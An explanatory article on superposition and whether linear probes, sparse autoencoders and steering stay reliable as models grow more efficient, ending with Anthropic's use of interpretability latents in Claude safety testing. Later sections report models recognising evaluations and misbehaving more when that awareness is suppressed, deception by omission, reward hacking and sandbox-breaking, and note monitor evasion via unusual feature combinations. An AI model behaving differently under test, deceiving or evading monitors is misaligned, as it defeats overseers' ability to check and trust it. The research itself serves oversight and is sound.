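A layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions, and linear tools can still read them if only a few are active at once. If features have random directions in a d-dimensional activation and k of them are active on one token, the typical error in a linear reading is about √(k/d), so the number of active features matters much more than the number stored. Reading every possible combination of k features reliably takes many more dimensions, because d then has to grow almost as fast as k². Nonlinear decoders need far fewer. A model could therefore store features as directions that no linear probe reads reliably, although experiments haven't yet shown that language models do this.

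### Two features in one dimension

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition squeezes a list of artificial features, x, through a layer with fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds a learned offset and applies the ReLU. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors in x̂, weighted by each feature's importance.

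Without the ReLU, the network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important. A small example shows why the ReLU changes this. Suppose the layer has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. The network could use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4.

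It could instead store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, the network recovers both exactly, because the other feature's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3.

Sharing the dimension gives a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below 4/7. If p is 0.05, the error is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with dropping. If p is 0.9, it is 0.27 with sharing and about 0.10 with dropping. Elhage and colleagues found experimentally that the best solution switches abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

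Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare decoders for two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance in both, while the best linear decoder recovers only half. A poor linear estimate of a feature's strength therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent. A yes-or-no probe does better in this example, because a positive value in that dimension nearly always means that the first feature is active and the second isn't.

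### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets as

D_i = ‖a_i‖² / Σ_j (â_i·a_j)²,

where a_i is the feature's direction and â_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself. In a triangle, each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two, so D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

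| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different groups lie in perpendicular subspaces, so they don't interfere with one another. The network gave perpendicular directions to some features that tended to occur together, if it had room. Features that rarely occur together can overlap with little interference.

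Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly specific to the toy model. The densest arrangement in the table stores fewer than three features per dimension, but a million features in 4,096 dimensions would be about 244 per dimension. That requires many small overlaps instead of a few large ones.

### Interference in thousands of dimensions

Two random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular when there are more dimensions. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random vector with d components, each squared component averages 1/d. The squared dot product with any fixed direction therefore also averages 1/d, which makes the typical overlap 1/√d. This is about 0.7 in two dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions.

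Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and a probe takes the dot product of the activation with the direction of an inactive feature. The correct reading is 0, but each active feature adds a small overlap, about 1/√d in size. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total error is typically about √k times a single overlap, or √(k/d).

Suppose a million features each have a probe like this, and a feature counts as present when its probe reads above 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions and 50 active features, the typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.11, and the threshold is about 4.5 times as large. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 4.5 standard deviations about three times in a million, so the million probes produce about three false alarms per token.

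| Dimensions | Active features | Typical error | False alarms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 700 |
| 8,192 | 100 | 0.11 | 3 |

Doubling the dimensions almost eliminates the false alarms, while doubling the active features raises them to about 700. Doubling both leaves the number of false alarms the same, because the error depends only on the ratio of active features to dimensions. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false alarms to about four per token but misses about three of the 100 active features.

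The total number of features matters much less. Storing ten million features instead of one million, with 50 still active, takes only about 22% more dimensions to keep the number of false alarms at three.

Interference also affects a single probe much less than a method that tries to list every active feature. When the number of active features rises from 50 to 100, a single probe's false alarm rate rises from 0.0003% to 0.07%, which many users would not notice. At that rate, a list of every feature above the threshold would contain about 700 false entries and 100 true ones.

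This arithmetic assumes that the directions are random, that all active features have the same strength, and that the total interference follows a Gaussian distribution. Real features vary in strength. An active feature at strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features at strength 1, because the error depends on the sum of the squared strengths. A feature at strength 0.3 would usually go undetected at a threshold of 0.5. But a trained probe can reduce its error by tilting away from features that often interfere.

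### Reading every combination

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical one. Suppose the 50 active features are the ones, out of a million, whose overlaps with the feature being read are most positive. These overlaps no longer cancel, and in 4,096 dimensions they add about 3.2 to a reading that should be 0.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to rule out such failures. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the familiar claim that an activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions a_i. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with h is within a tolerance ε of the feature's true strength x_i, for every combination of at most k active features out of m.

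A feature's probe vector can differ from its direction. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly even though the two directions overlap heavily. A probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but those directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues point out that this helps explain why an SAE latent can have different encoder and decoder weights. But if all the directions and probes have length close to 1, each feature's probe has to point almost the same way as its direction.

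Their bounds, leaving out constant factors that depend on ε, are:

- With a nonlinear decoder, d of order k log(m/k) is enough.
- With linear probes, d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and order k² log m is enough.

The nonlinear bound is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The decoder returns the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the activation exactly.

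To show that order k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes, Garg and colleagues use random directions with components of ±1/√d. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features can change any reading by at most ε. Random directions achieve this when d is about 4k² ln(m)/ε². For a million features with 50 active and a tolerance of 0.5, that is about 550,000 dimensions.

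The other half of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better. In the table of all dot products b_i·a_j between probes and directions, the diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed d. A theorem by Alon shows that the off-diagonal entries of such a table can all be tiny only if its rank is high. So when d is too small, any group of about m/(4k) features must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

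Every group of that size contains an interfering pair, so there must be many such pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, gives a minimum number, which implies that some probe has at least 2k features that each interfere with it by more than ε/k. At least k of them push the reading in the same direction, so activating those k together causes an error larger than ε.

Thresholding a probe's output doesn't avoid this lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same bound when each feature is either present or absent and a linear classifier only has to tell which. Adding a ReLU to each probe doesn't avoid it either.

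### What the gap means

A layer whose number of dimensions falls between the two bounds can store features linearly without all of them being linearly readable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. Nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding needs about 20,000. A typical transformer's activations have 4,096.

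These figures set the unknown constants in the bounds to 1, so they are only a rough guide. If a layer has fewer dimensions than the lower bound, at least one feature has no linear probe that works on every combination of features, but probes may still work on most inputs. By the earlier arithmetic, a layer with 8,192 dimensions would produce only three false alarms per token with 100 active features, even though it has far fewer than 20,000 dimensions.

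The gap is a smaller problem for steering than for probing. Once the operator has found a_i, adding αa_i to an activation raises the strength of feature i by α, whether or not a linear probe can read that feature.

The requirement for linear reading doesn't by itself prevent a layer from holding a very large number of features, because for a fixed k and ε, the number that linear probes can read grows exponentially with d. If only five features are active and the tolerance is 0.5, the random construction needs about 5,500 dimensions for a million features and about 6,400 for ten million.

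This exponential growth depends on k staying fixed. Elhage and colleagues consider the case where every feature has the same chance of being active, regardless of how many features there are. Doubling the number of features then doubles the number active, and capacity grows only in proportion to d, even with a nonlinear decoder. A layer can hold exponentially more features only if the added features are so rare that the number active on each token hardly changes.

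### Typical inputs

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) connects the worst case with the √(k/d) calculation. Vompa fixes one combination of features and draws the directions at random, rather than requiring a probe to work on every combination. Linear decoding then needs only d of order k log m. In the worst case, k overlaps of size 1/√d add up to k/√d, so d has to grow with k². When the signs are random, they add up to only about √(k/d), so d has to grow only with k.

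Under Vompa's formula, a layer with a million features, 50 of them active, needs about 7,000 dimensions for a 95% chance that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value, assuming no other noise. The worst-case construction needed 550,000. In Vompa's simulations, which had up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, the Gaussian approximation came close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare. This supports using the approximation for the false-alarm calculation, although the simulated layers were much smaller.

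Text doesn't combine features at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. The overlap makes both easier to detect in ordinary text, but could cause an error when someone writes about Christmas in July. But in the toy model, features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, which reduces interference below the random level. So features could be easier or harder to read in real text than in the random case.

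The worst case matters more if someone is trying to evade a monitor, because they can search for unusual combinations of features. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input.

### Storing features and computing with them

A model also has to use the features it stores, and this may limit their number well before storage does. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that uses d dimensions to compute with about d^1.5 features at a time, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 260,000 features for d = 4,096. Adler and Shavit get close to d², or about 17 million, by applying a threshold after each stage to remove accumulated interference.

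Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them. An exponential storage capacity therefore probably overstates how many features a model can work with.

A model could, however, use features that linear probes can't read. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle carry out iterative nonlinear decoding. But this would give up the computational advantage of linear formats.

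### A test on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders and iterative decoding on artificial activations. They made the activations by multiplying lists of feature strengths by a random matrix, usually with 10 features active at random strengths between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test.

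This split can mislead a linear probe because, during training, the second-half features appear only when the first feature is absent. If the layer is too crowded for the probe to isolate the first feature, the probe can reduce its training error by treating the second-half features as evidence against the first, a rule that causes mistakes in the test.

The iterative method, called FISTA, works on one activation at a time using a dictionary of feature directions. It starts with every feature's strength at zero and compares the resulting reconstruction with the activation. It then adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, shrinks them towards zero, and repeats this at least a hundred times. Once the reconstruction accounts for a feature, that feature's overlap with other directions no longer counts as evidence for them. An SAE's encoder usually computes its latents in a single step.

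When FISTA had the true dictionary, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to classify them. When FISTA had to learn the dictionary from data, its accuracy was 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more features, FISTA fell behind the probe. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

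Keeping the SAEs' dictionaries but replacing their encoders with FISTA barely improved recovery of the true features, so the main problem was the dictionaries. With 5,000 features, the dictionary vectors pointed in largely wrong directions, with cosine similarities to the true ones of only about 0.2 to 0.35. A TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only about 3% of them matched active features. Learning the dictionary with FISTA gave similarly poor directions at that size.

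In a test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, SAEs did worse than a linear probe however many training examples they had. FISTA with a learned dictionary reached 88% accuracy once it had at least 1,000 examples, while the probe reached 68%.

The layer in that test had 10 active features in only 47 dimensions, so √(k/d) is about 0.46, four times the error for 50 features in 4,096 dimensions. The test therefore shows what happens near the limit at which even a nonlinear decoder can recover the features, and a language model may be far from that limit.

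Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on activations from real language models, using eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for FISTA with a learned dictionary, 95.6% for a linear probe on the activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, FISTA scored 92.4% and the other two each scored 92.2%.

If linear probes were missing much of the relevant information, FISTA's advantage would probably be larger. Wu and Wei's truth task also suggests that linear probes miss little, since replacing the probe with a small neural network hardly changed the result. But both comparisons used test texts similar to the training texts, where a probe can rely on combinations of concepts it has already seen. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they couldn't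 repeat their main test on a language model.

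## Would more efficient models become too polysemantic for these tools?

More efficient models may have more polysemantic neurons, but that alone wouldn't stop linear tools from working, because they use directions rather than individual neurons. The main risk is interference between features, which depends mostly on how many are active at once. Studies of fixed-size models at several points in training generally found that probes and steering worked better later in training. Pruning a model or rounding its weights shifts its activations, which can make an existing sparse autoencoder unreliable even if the model hasn't packed in more features.

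### The argument from efficiency

Suppose developers get more ability out of a model without making its activation vectors longer. The worry is that:

1. the model stores more features per dimension;
2. tighter packing increases the interference between features;
3. beyond some point, interference defeats linear tools.

The argument applies only to models that improve while their width stays the same, because extra dimensions reduce interference.

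### When features share dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains superposition by how much a feature benefits from more capacity, meaning a larger share of a dimension. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. If extra capacity has diminishing returns, the network does best by giving many features a small share each, so they overlap. If the returns increase, it does best by giving some features a whole dimension each and ignoring the rest.

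They worked this out exactly for a small network that predicts v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The threshold λ depends on how many dimensions the features have to compete for. The kurtosis k is higher when features are rarely active, and the formula applies when k is above 3. Below that, features never share.

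If each feature is active with probability p, always at the same strength but with a random sign, then k = 1/p. Features active one time in ten share dimensions if their importance is between 22% and 100% of λ. For features active one time in a hundred, the range is 2% to 100%. The network gives each feature above the range a whole dimension and ignores features below it.

This partly supports the claim that efficient models store more features per dimension. If better training uncovers more useful features and the width stays the same, λ rises. Some features that had a dimension to themselves must then share one, but the layer drops the least important features, even though they would be useful.

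### Superposition and the loss

Superposition may also explain much of why bigger models perform better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. They controlled superposition with weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights at every step. Strong weight decay left roughly one feature per dimension, while weak or negative weight decay produced heavy superposition.

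With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network ignored. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the network's width. With heavy superposition, the network represented far more features, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. When the features had similar frequencies, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halved it.

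Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its vector in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for each model family and test dataset, the loss fell as 1/m^0.91. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so increasing the width would barely reduce the loss if the models had little superposition.

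The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared overlap can't be below about 92% of 1/4,096, whatever the model has learned. The result shows that token vectors are spread fairly evenly, but we can't infer much from it about features in the middle layers, where probes usually work best.

If the theory is right, developers have a reason to encourage superposition, because a small model with more superposition could match a larger one with less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make models harder to interpret. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* calls that a real problem for AI safety research.

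### More features need not mean more interference

Packing in more features raises interference less than one might expect. For ν directions in m dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least

√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))].

In 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.011 for 8,192 features and 0.0156 for a million. For ten million it is still 0.0156, because the formula levels off at 1/√m, the typical overlap of random directions.

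A layer that already holds many features per dimension could therefore store ten times as many with almost no change in their typical overlap. The interference in a single reading would grow mainly if more features were active on each token, and then only with the square root of the number active. At a fixed width, four times as many active features would double the interference. The weakest point in the argument is that nobody has established whether efficient models activate many more features per token.

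Steering depends on the same overlaps. In 4,096 dimensions, a steering vector of strength 10 would shift the reading of a typical unrelated feature by about 0.16, whether the layer holds a million features or ten million, though it would affect more features in the second case.

Steering may depend more on finding the right direction than on how many features share the layer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested this on artificial data with superposition, using measures of separation that predict steerability in real models. These measures closely tracked how well the recovered direction matched the true one, but correlated only weakly with the sparsity of the superposition.

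### Longer training at a fixed width

Training checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training, are the best available test of this worry. The model learns more between checkpoints, but its activation vectors keep the same number of dimensions. Wu and Wei trained last-token truth probes on checkpoints of OLMo-3, with a million labels each. In the 7-billion-parameter model, probe error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training and 0.105 at the end of the second, but was 0.111 in the released base model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the released version.

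This is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were correct, but it doesn't show that interference stayed constant. Later checkpoints know more facts, and that alone would make truth probes more accurate. Interference could have risen at the same time, as long as it reduced accuracy by less than the new knowledge increased it.

Other studies of training mostly agree. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a truth probe on Pythia-6.9B improved steadily between about 3,000 and 80,000 steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that their probe for the task assigned to a name improved throughout the training of Pythia-1.4B, but showed no clear trend in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The smaller models may never have learned the task, so this isn't good evidence of crowding. Other researchers have also reported that the Pythia models had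 too little training for their capacity. If so, these results can't show what happens when a layer fills up.

Steering seems to improve with training too. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, towards six emotions, after briefly training each checkpoint on dialogue so that it could follow prompts. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less reliably. Before steering towards anger worked, the model could already express anger when prompted, so the delay wasn't just because the model lacked the concept. However, the study used the same steering strength throughout, so a change in the typical length of the activations could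 account for part of the trend.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for personality traits appeared early in the training of Apertus-8B and OLMo-3 and then stayed stable. Vectors from early checkpoints could often steer the later assistant versions, though vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. If further training had forced the model to rearrange its features to make room for new ones, the early vectors should have stopped working. The closest case to this was the trait "evil" in Apertus, where vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant.

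### Pruning and rounding the weights

Compression reduces the memory or compute needed to run a trained model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Neither usually changes the number of dimensions in the activation vectors, so a compressed model that keeps the same features has more features per bit of memory but the same number per dimension.

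In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the 16-bit weights of Gemma 2 2B and ran the original and rounded models on the same text with the same SAE. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, so lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived | Latents with correlation below 0.5 |
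|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, nearly half the latents no longer closely matched their original activity, although perplexity had barely changed. Developers who check only perplexity could therefore deploy a model that their SAE no longer describes well. Duan used the simplest form of rounding, and more careful methods would probably do less damage.

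How developers prune also matters. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) removed half the weights from four models and tested the models' original SAEs on the pruned versions. The simplest pruning method removes the smallest weights. This can change the activations a great deal, because a small weight may multiply a large input. For example, a weight of 0.1 that multiplies an input of 20 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 that multiplies an input of 1. A method called Wanda also accounts for the size of the inputs.

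On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE explained 88% of the variance in the original model's activations, 86% after Wanda pruning and 79% after removing the smallest weights. The researchers also switched off latents to remove a misleading correlation, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. The score for this fell from 0.28 to 0.25 after Wanda and to 0.18 after removing the smallest weights. Even with Wanda, the pruned model had a perplexity of 212, which suggests that pruning had removed a good deal of its ability and not just made it more compact.

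An existing SAE can fail because the activations have changed, even if a new SAE would work just as well. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) trained new SAEs on pruned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. On these pruned models, the original SAEs did only slightly worse overall than the new ones, and on one measure for Gemma's attention outputs they did better, scoring 0.852 against 0.824. But the study compared different SAEs on the same pruned models. Testing whether pruning makes features harder to separate would require training equivalent SAEs on the pruned and original models and comparing their errors.

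Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, would be a better test of this worry. If the small model has shorter activation vectors but keeps most of the larger model's features, it has more features per dimension. Removing whole dimensions from a trained model would raise the same question. The study of four pruned models covers neither method.

### Polysemantic neurons and readable directions

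Polysemantic neurons are already common in models where linear tools work. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to one class of film review with the 30% that responded most strongly to another. The two groups overlapped by more than 60%, about twice the overlap expected by chance.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't interfere. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so a linear probe along either one reads its feature perfectly. Steering along one direction doesn't change the other feature, and an SAE could learn each direction as a separate latent.

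So we can't tell from a count of polysemantic neurons whether the tools will fail. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also notes that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and proposes using SAEs to estimate a layer's effective number of features instead. That estimate would be more relevant to the argument, though it could inherit the SAE's errors, such as splitting one feature into several latents.

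### The model relies on linear readings too

The best reason to expect linear tools to keep working is that the model's own layers also begin by taking dot products with the activation. Interference that makes a direction useless to a probe also makes it useless to a neuron reading that direction. In Liu and colleagues' toy model with heavy superposition, this interference causes the loss. Training therefore favors packing in more features only while they reduce the loss by more than the added interference increases it.

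But the model can correct some of the errors, since a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference. A probe with a threshold can do the same, but it can't combine many corrected readings over several layers, as a model can. So a model could keep using features that no single linear probe reads reliably. At least for truth, though, Wu and Wei's nonlinear probes found nothing that linear probes had missed.

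A model can also perform well despite errors that would be a problem for an overseer. Suppose a feature for sabotage is present on one token in 100,000, and a probe wrongly detects it on 0.1% of tokens. The overseer gets about 100 false alarms for every real case. The same errors may have little effect on the model's loss if each one only slightly changes its next-token probabilities. Training reduces errors according to their effect on the loss, and in Liu and colleagues' toy model the more common features tended to have longer vectors. When frequencies were very uneven, the important features probably also had smaller overlaps. More of the interference would then fall on rare features.

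Duan's results support part of this objection, since many latents became less accurate while the model predicted text about as well as before. At 6 bits, only 5% of latents in the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Rarer latents were no more fragile once Duan accounted for how strongly they activated. A model's tolerance for noise also has limits, because a model that relies on a rare feature to carry out a long plan would fail too if interference drowned out that feature when the model needed it.

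### Sparser models

Mixture-of-experts models could reduce or increase interference. Each token passes through only a few experts, so fewer features may be active on it. But all the experts write to the same residual stream, and adding experts doesn't make the stream wider.

Wu and Wei compared two of these models with ordinary models from the same families, using the last-token truth probe. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion on each token. The line fitted to ordinary models predicts a probe error of 0.089 at 3 billion parameters and 0.028 at 35 billion. Qwen's error was 0.044, which the line predicts for an ordinary model with about 13 billion parameters. Gemma-4 26B-A4B had an error of 0.071, matching the prediction for an ordinary model with about 15 billion.

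The parameters a token doesn't use therefore don't seem to make truth harder to read. But the Qwen3.5 comparison extrapolates from ordinary models with at most 9 billion parameters, and neither result measures polysemanticity directly.

Developers could also train models to have less superposition, but experiments on small networks suggest that this would hurt performance. When features were rare, Liu and colleagues' networks had much higher losses with little superposition than with heavy superposition. Scherlis and colleagues found that the amount of sharing among features depends on the architecture, and suggested that changing the activation function could help control it. Sachan said in an online reply to a reader that changing a language model's architecture might reduce polysemanticity but make the model perform somewhat worse. No one knows how much performance a full-sized language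 model would lose.

Nvidia's nGPT architecture keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length, which Liu and colleagues think encourages superposition, and it performs better than comparable models. Researchers could test whether such gains make features harder to read by probing nGPT and an ordinary transformer of the same width, trained on the same text.

### What would confirm the worry

The clearest evidence would be probe error that rises as a model of fixed width gets better at predicting text. The test should use only facts that every checkpoint has learned, so that new knowledge can't mask an increase in interference. It should also include rare features and measure how many cases a probe misses at a very low false alarm rate, because overseers would notice the damage there first.

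A linear probe's error could also rise for other reasons, such as the model no longer representing a property that is no longer useful. Training a nonlinear probe on each checkpoint would help to distinguish these causes. If only the linear probe got worse, the information would still be there, but in a form that linear tools can't extract. If both got worse, the model might have lost the information.

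Researchers could run similar tests on the other tools. For SAEs, they would train a new one on each checkpoint, with the same width and number of active latents, and see whether reconstruction error rises. For steering, they would keep the vector's length a fixed fraction of the typical activation length and see whether damage to unrelated abilities grows. Wu and Wei's OLMo-3 experiment already covers much of the probe test, but it would need a filter for facts that the earliest checkpoint knows and a nonlinear probe at every checkpoint.

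## Which changes other than size could break the tools?

New training methods and very long reasoning seem to threaten these tools more than the architectures developers have adopted so far do. Post-training preserves at least some directions from earlier in training but can change which inputs activate them, so a probe's threshold or a latent's label can go out of date. Long reasoning produces far more latent activity than a person can read, and it may spread one computation over many tokens. Anthropic nevertheless uses interpretability tools on its newest models. Further in the future, models may use concepts that nobody can label.

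### Latents in Claude's safety tests

A system card is the report on safety and capabilities that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. One subject was evaluation awareness, the model's representation of its situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test and still be unsafe.

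*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often as post-training went on. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, such latents were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers steered against them, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test. In some cases it also misbehaved more often, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

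Anthropic also inhibited representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and monitored latents to investigate cases where the model had deceived by omission. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE latents as practical tools alongside attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence an output, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations.

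Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the steering result: inhibiting evaluation awareness made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two explanations. Real users might get more harmful help than the tests suggest, because the model would be less likely to treat their requests as tests. Or treating a request as a possible test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would protect against real misuse too. Zvi thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same latents are as active on real misuse attempts as on staged ones.

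Steering also reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned a test, but it had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much evaluation awareness affects behaviour, because much of that awareness remained.

Anthropic used SAEs during training too. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from post-training. It lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes a pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and checked latents for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

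Anthropic released its newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They are two versions of one underlying model. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each one for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

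The rise could mean that the model represents tests more often, or that the investigator can interpret its representations more easily. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness and checks whether the choice changes. This uncertainty matters for the release because both versions expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says these suspicions make the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company relies on evidence from interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and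 external tests.

### Thousands of latents per reply

Anthropic researchers Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a practical limit on this work in *Circuits Updates*. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. If an SAE has 50 active latents per token, for example, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations. Many of them concern syntax or word choice, which rarely matter for safety.

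Researchers have tried averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. This SAE produces one short list of active latents per turn. In one example, an assistant wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

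To compare the two, Der and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 match lists of latents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turns. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often name specific words in the text. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time. The researchers ask readers to treat the update like early results shared at a lab meeting.

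Averaging helps with properties that last for a whole turn and hurts with brief ones. If a feature has strength x on r of a turn's n tokens, its strength in the average is

(r/n) × x.

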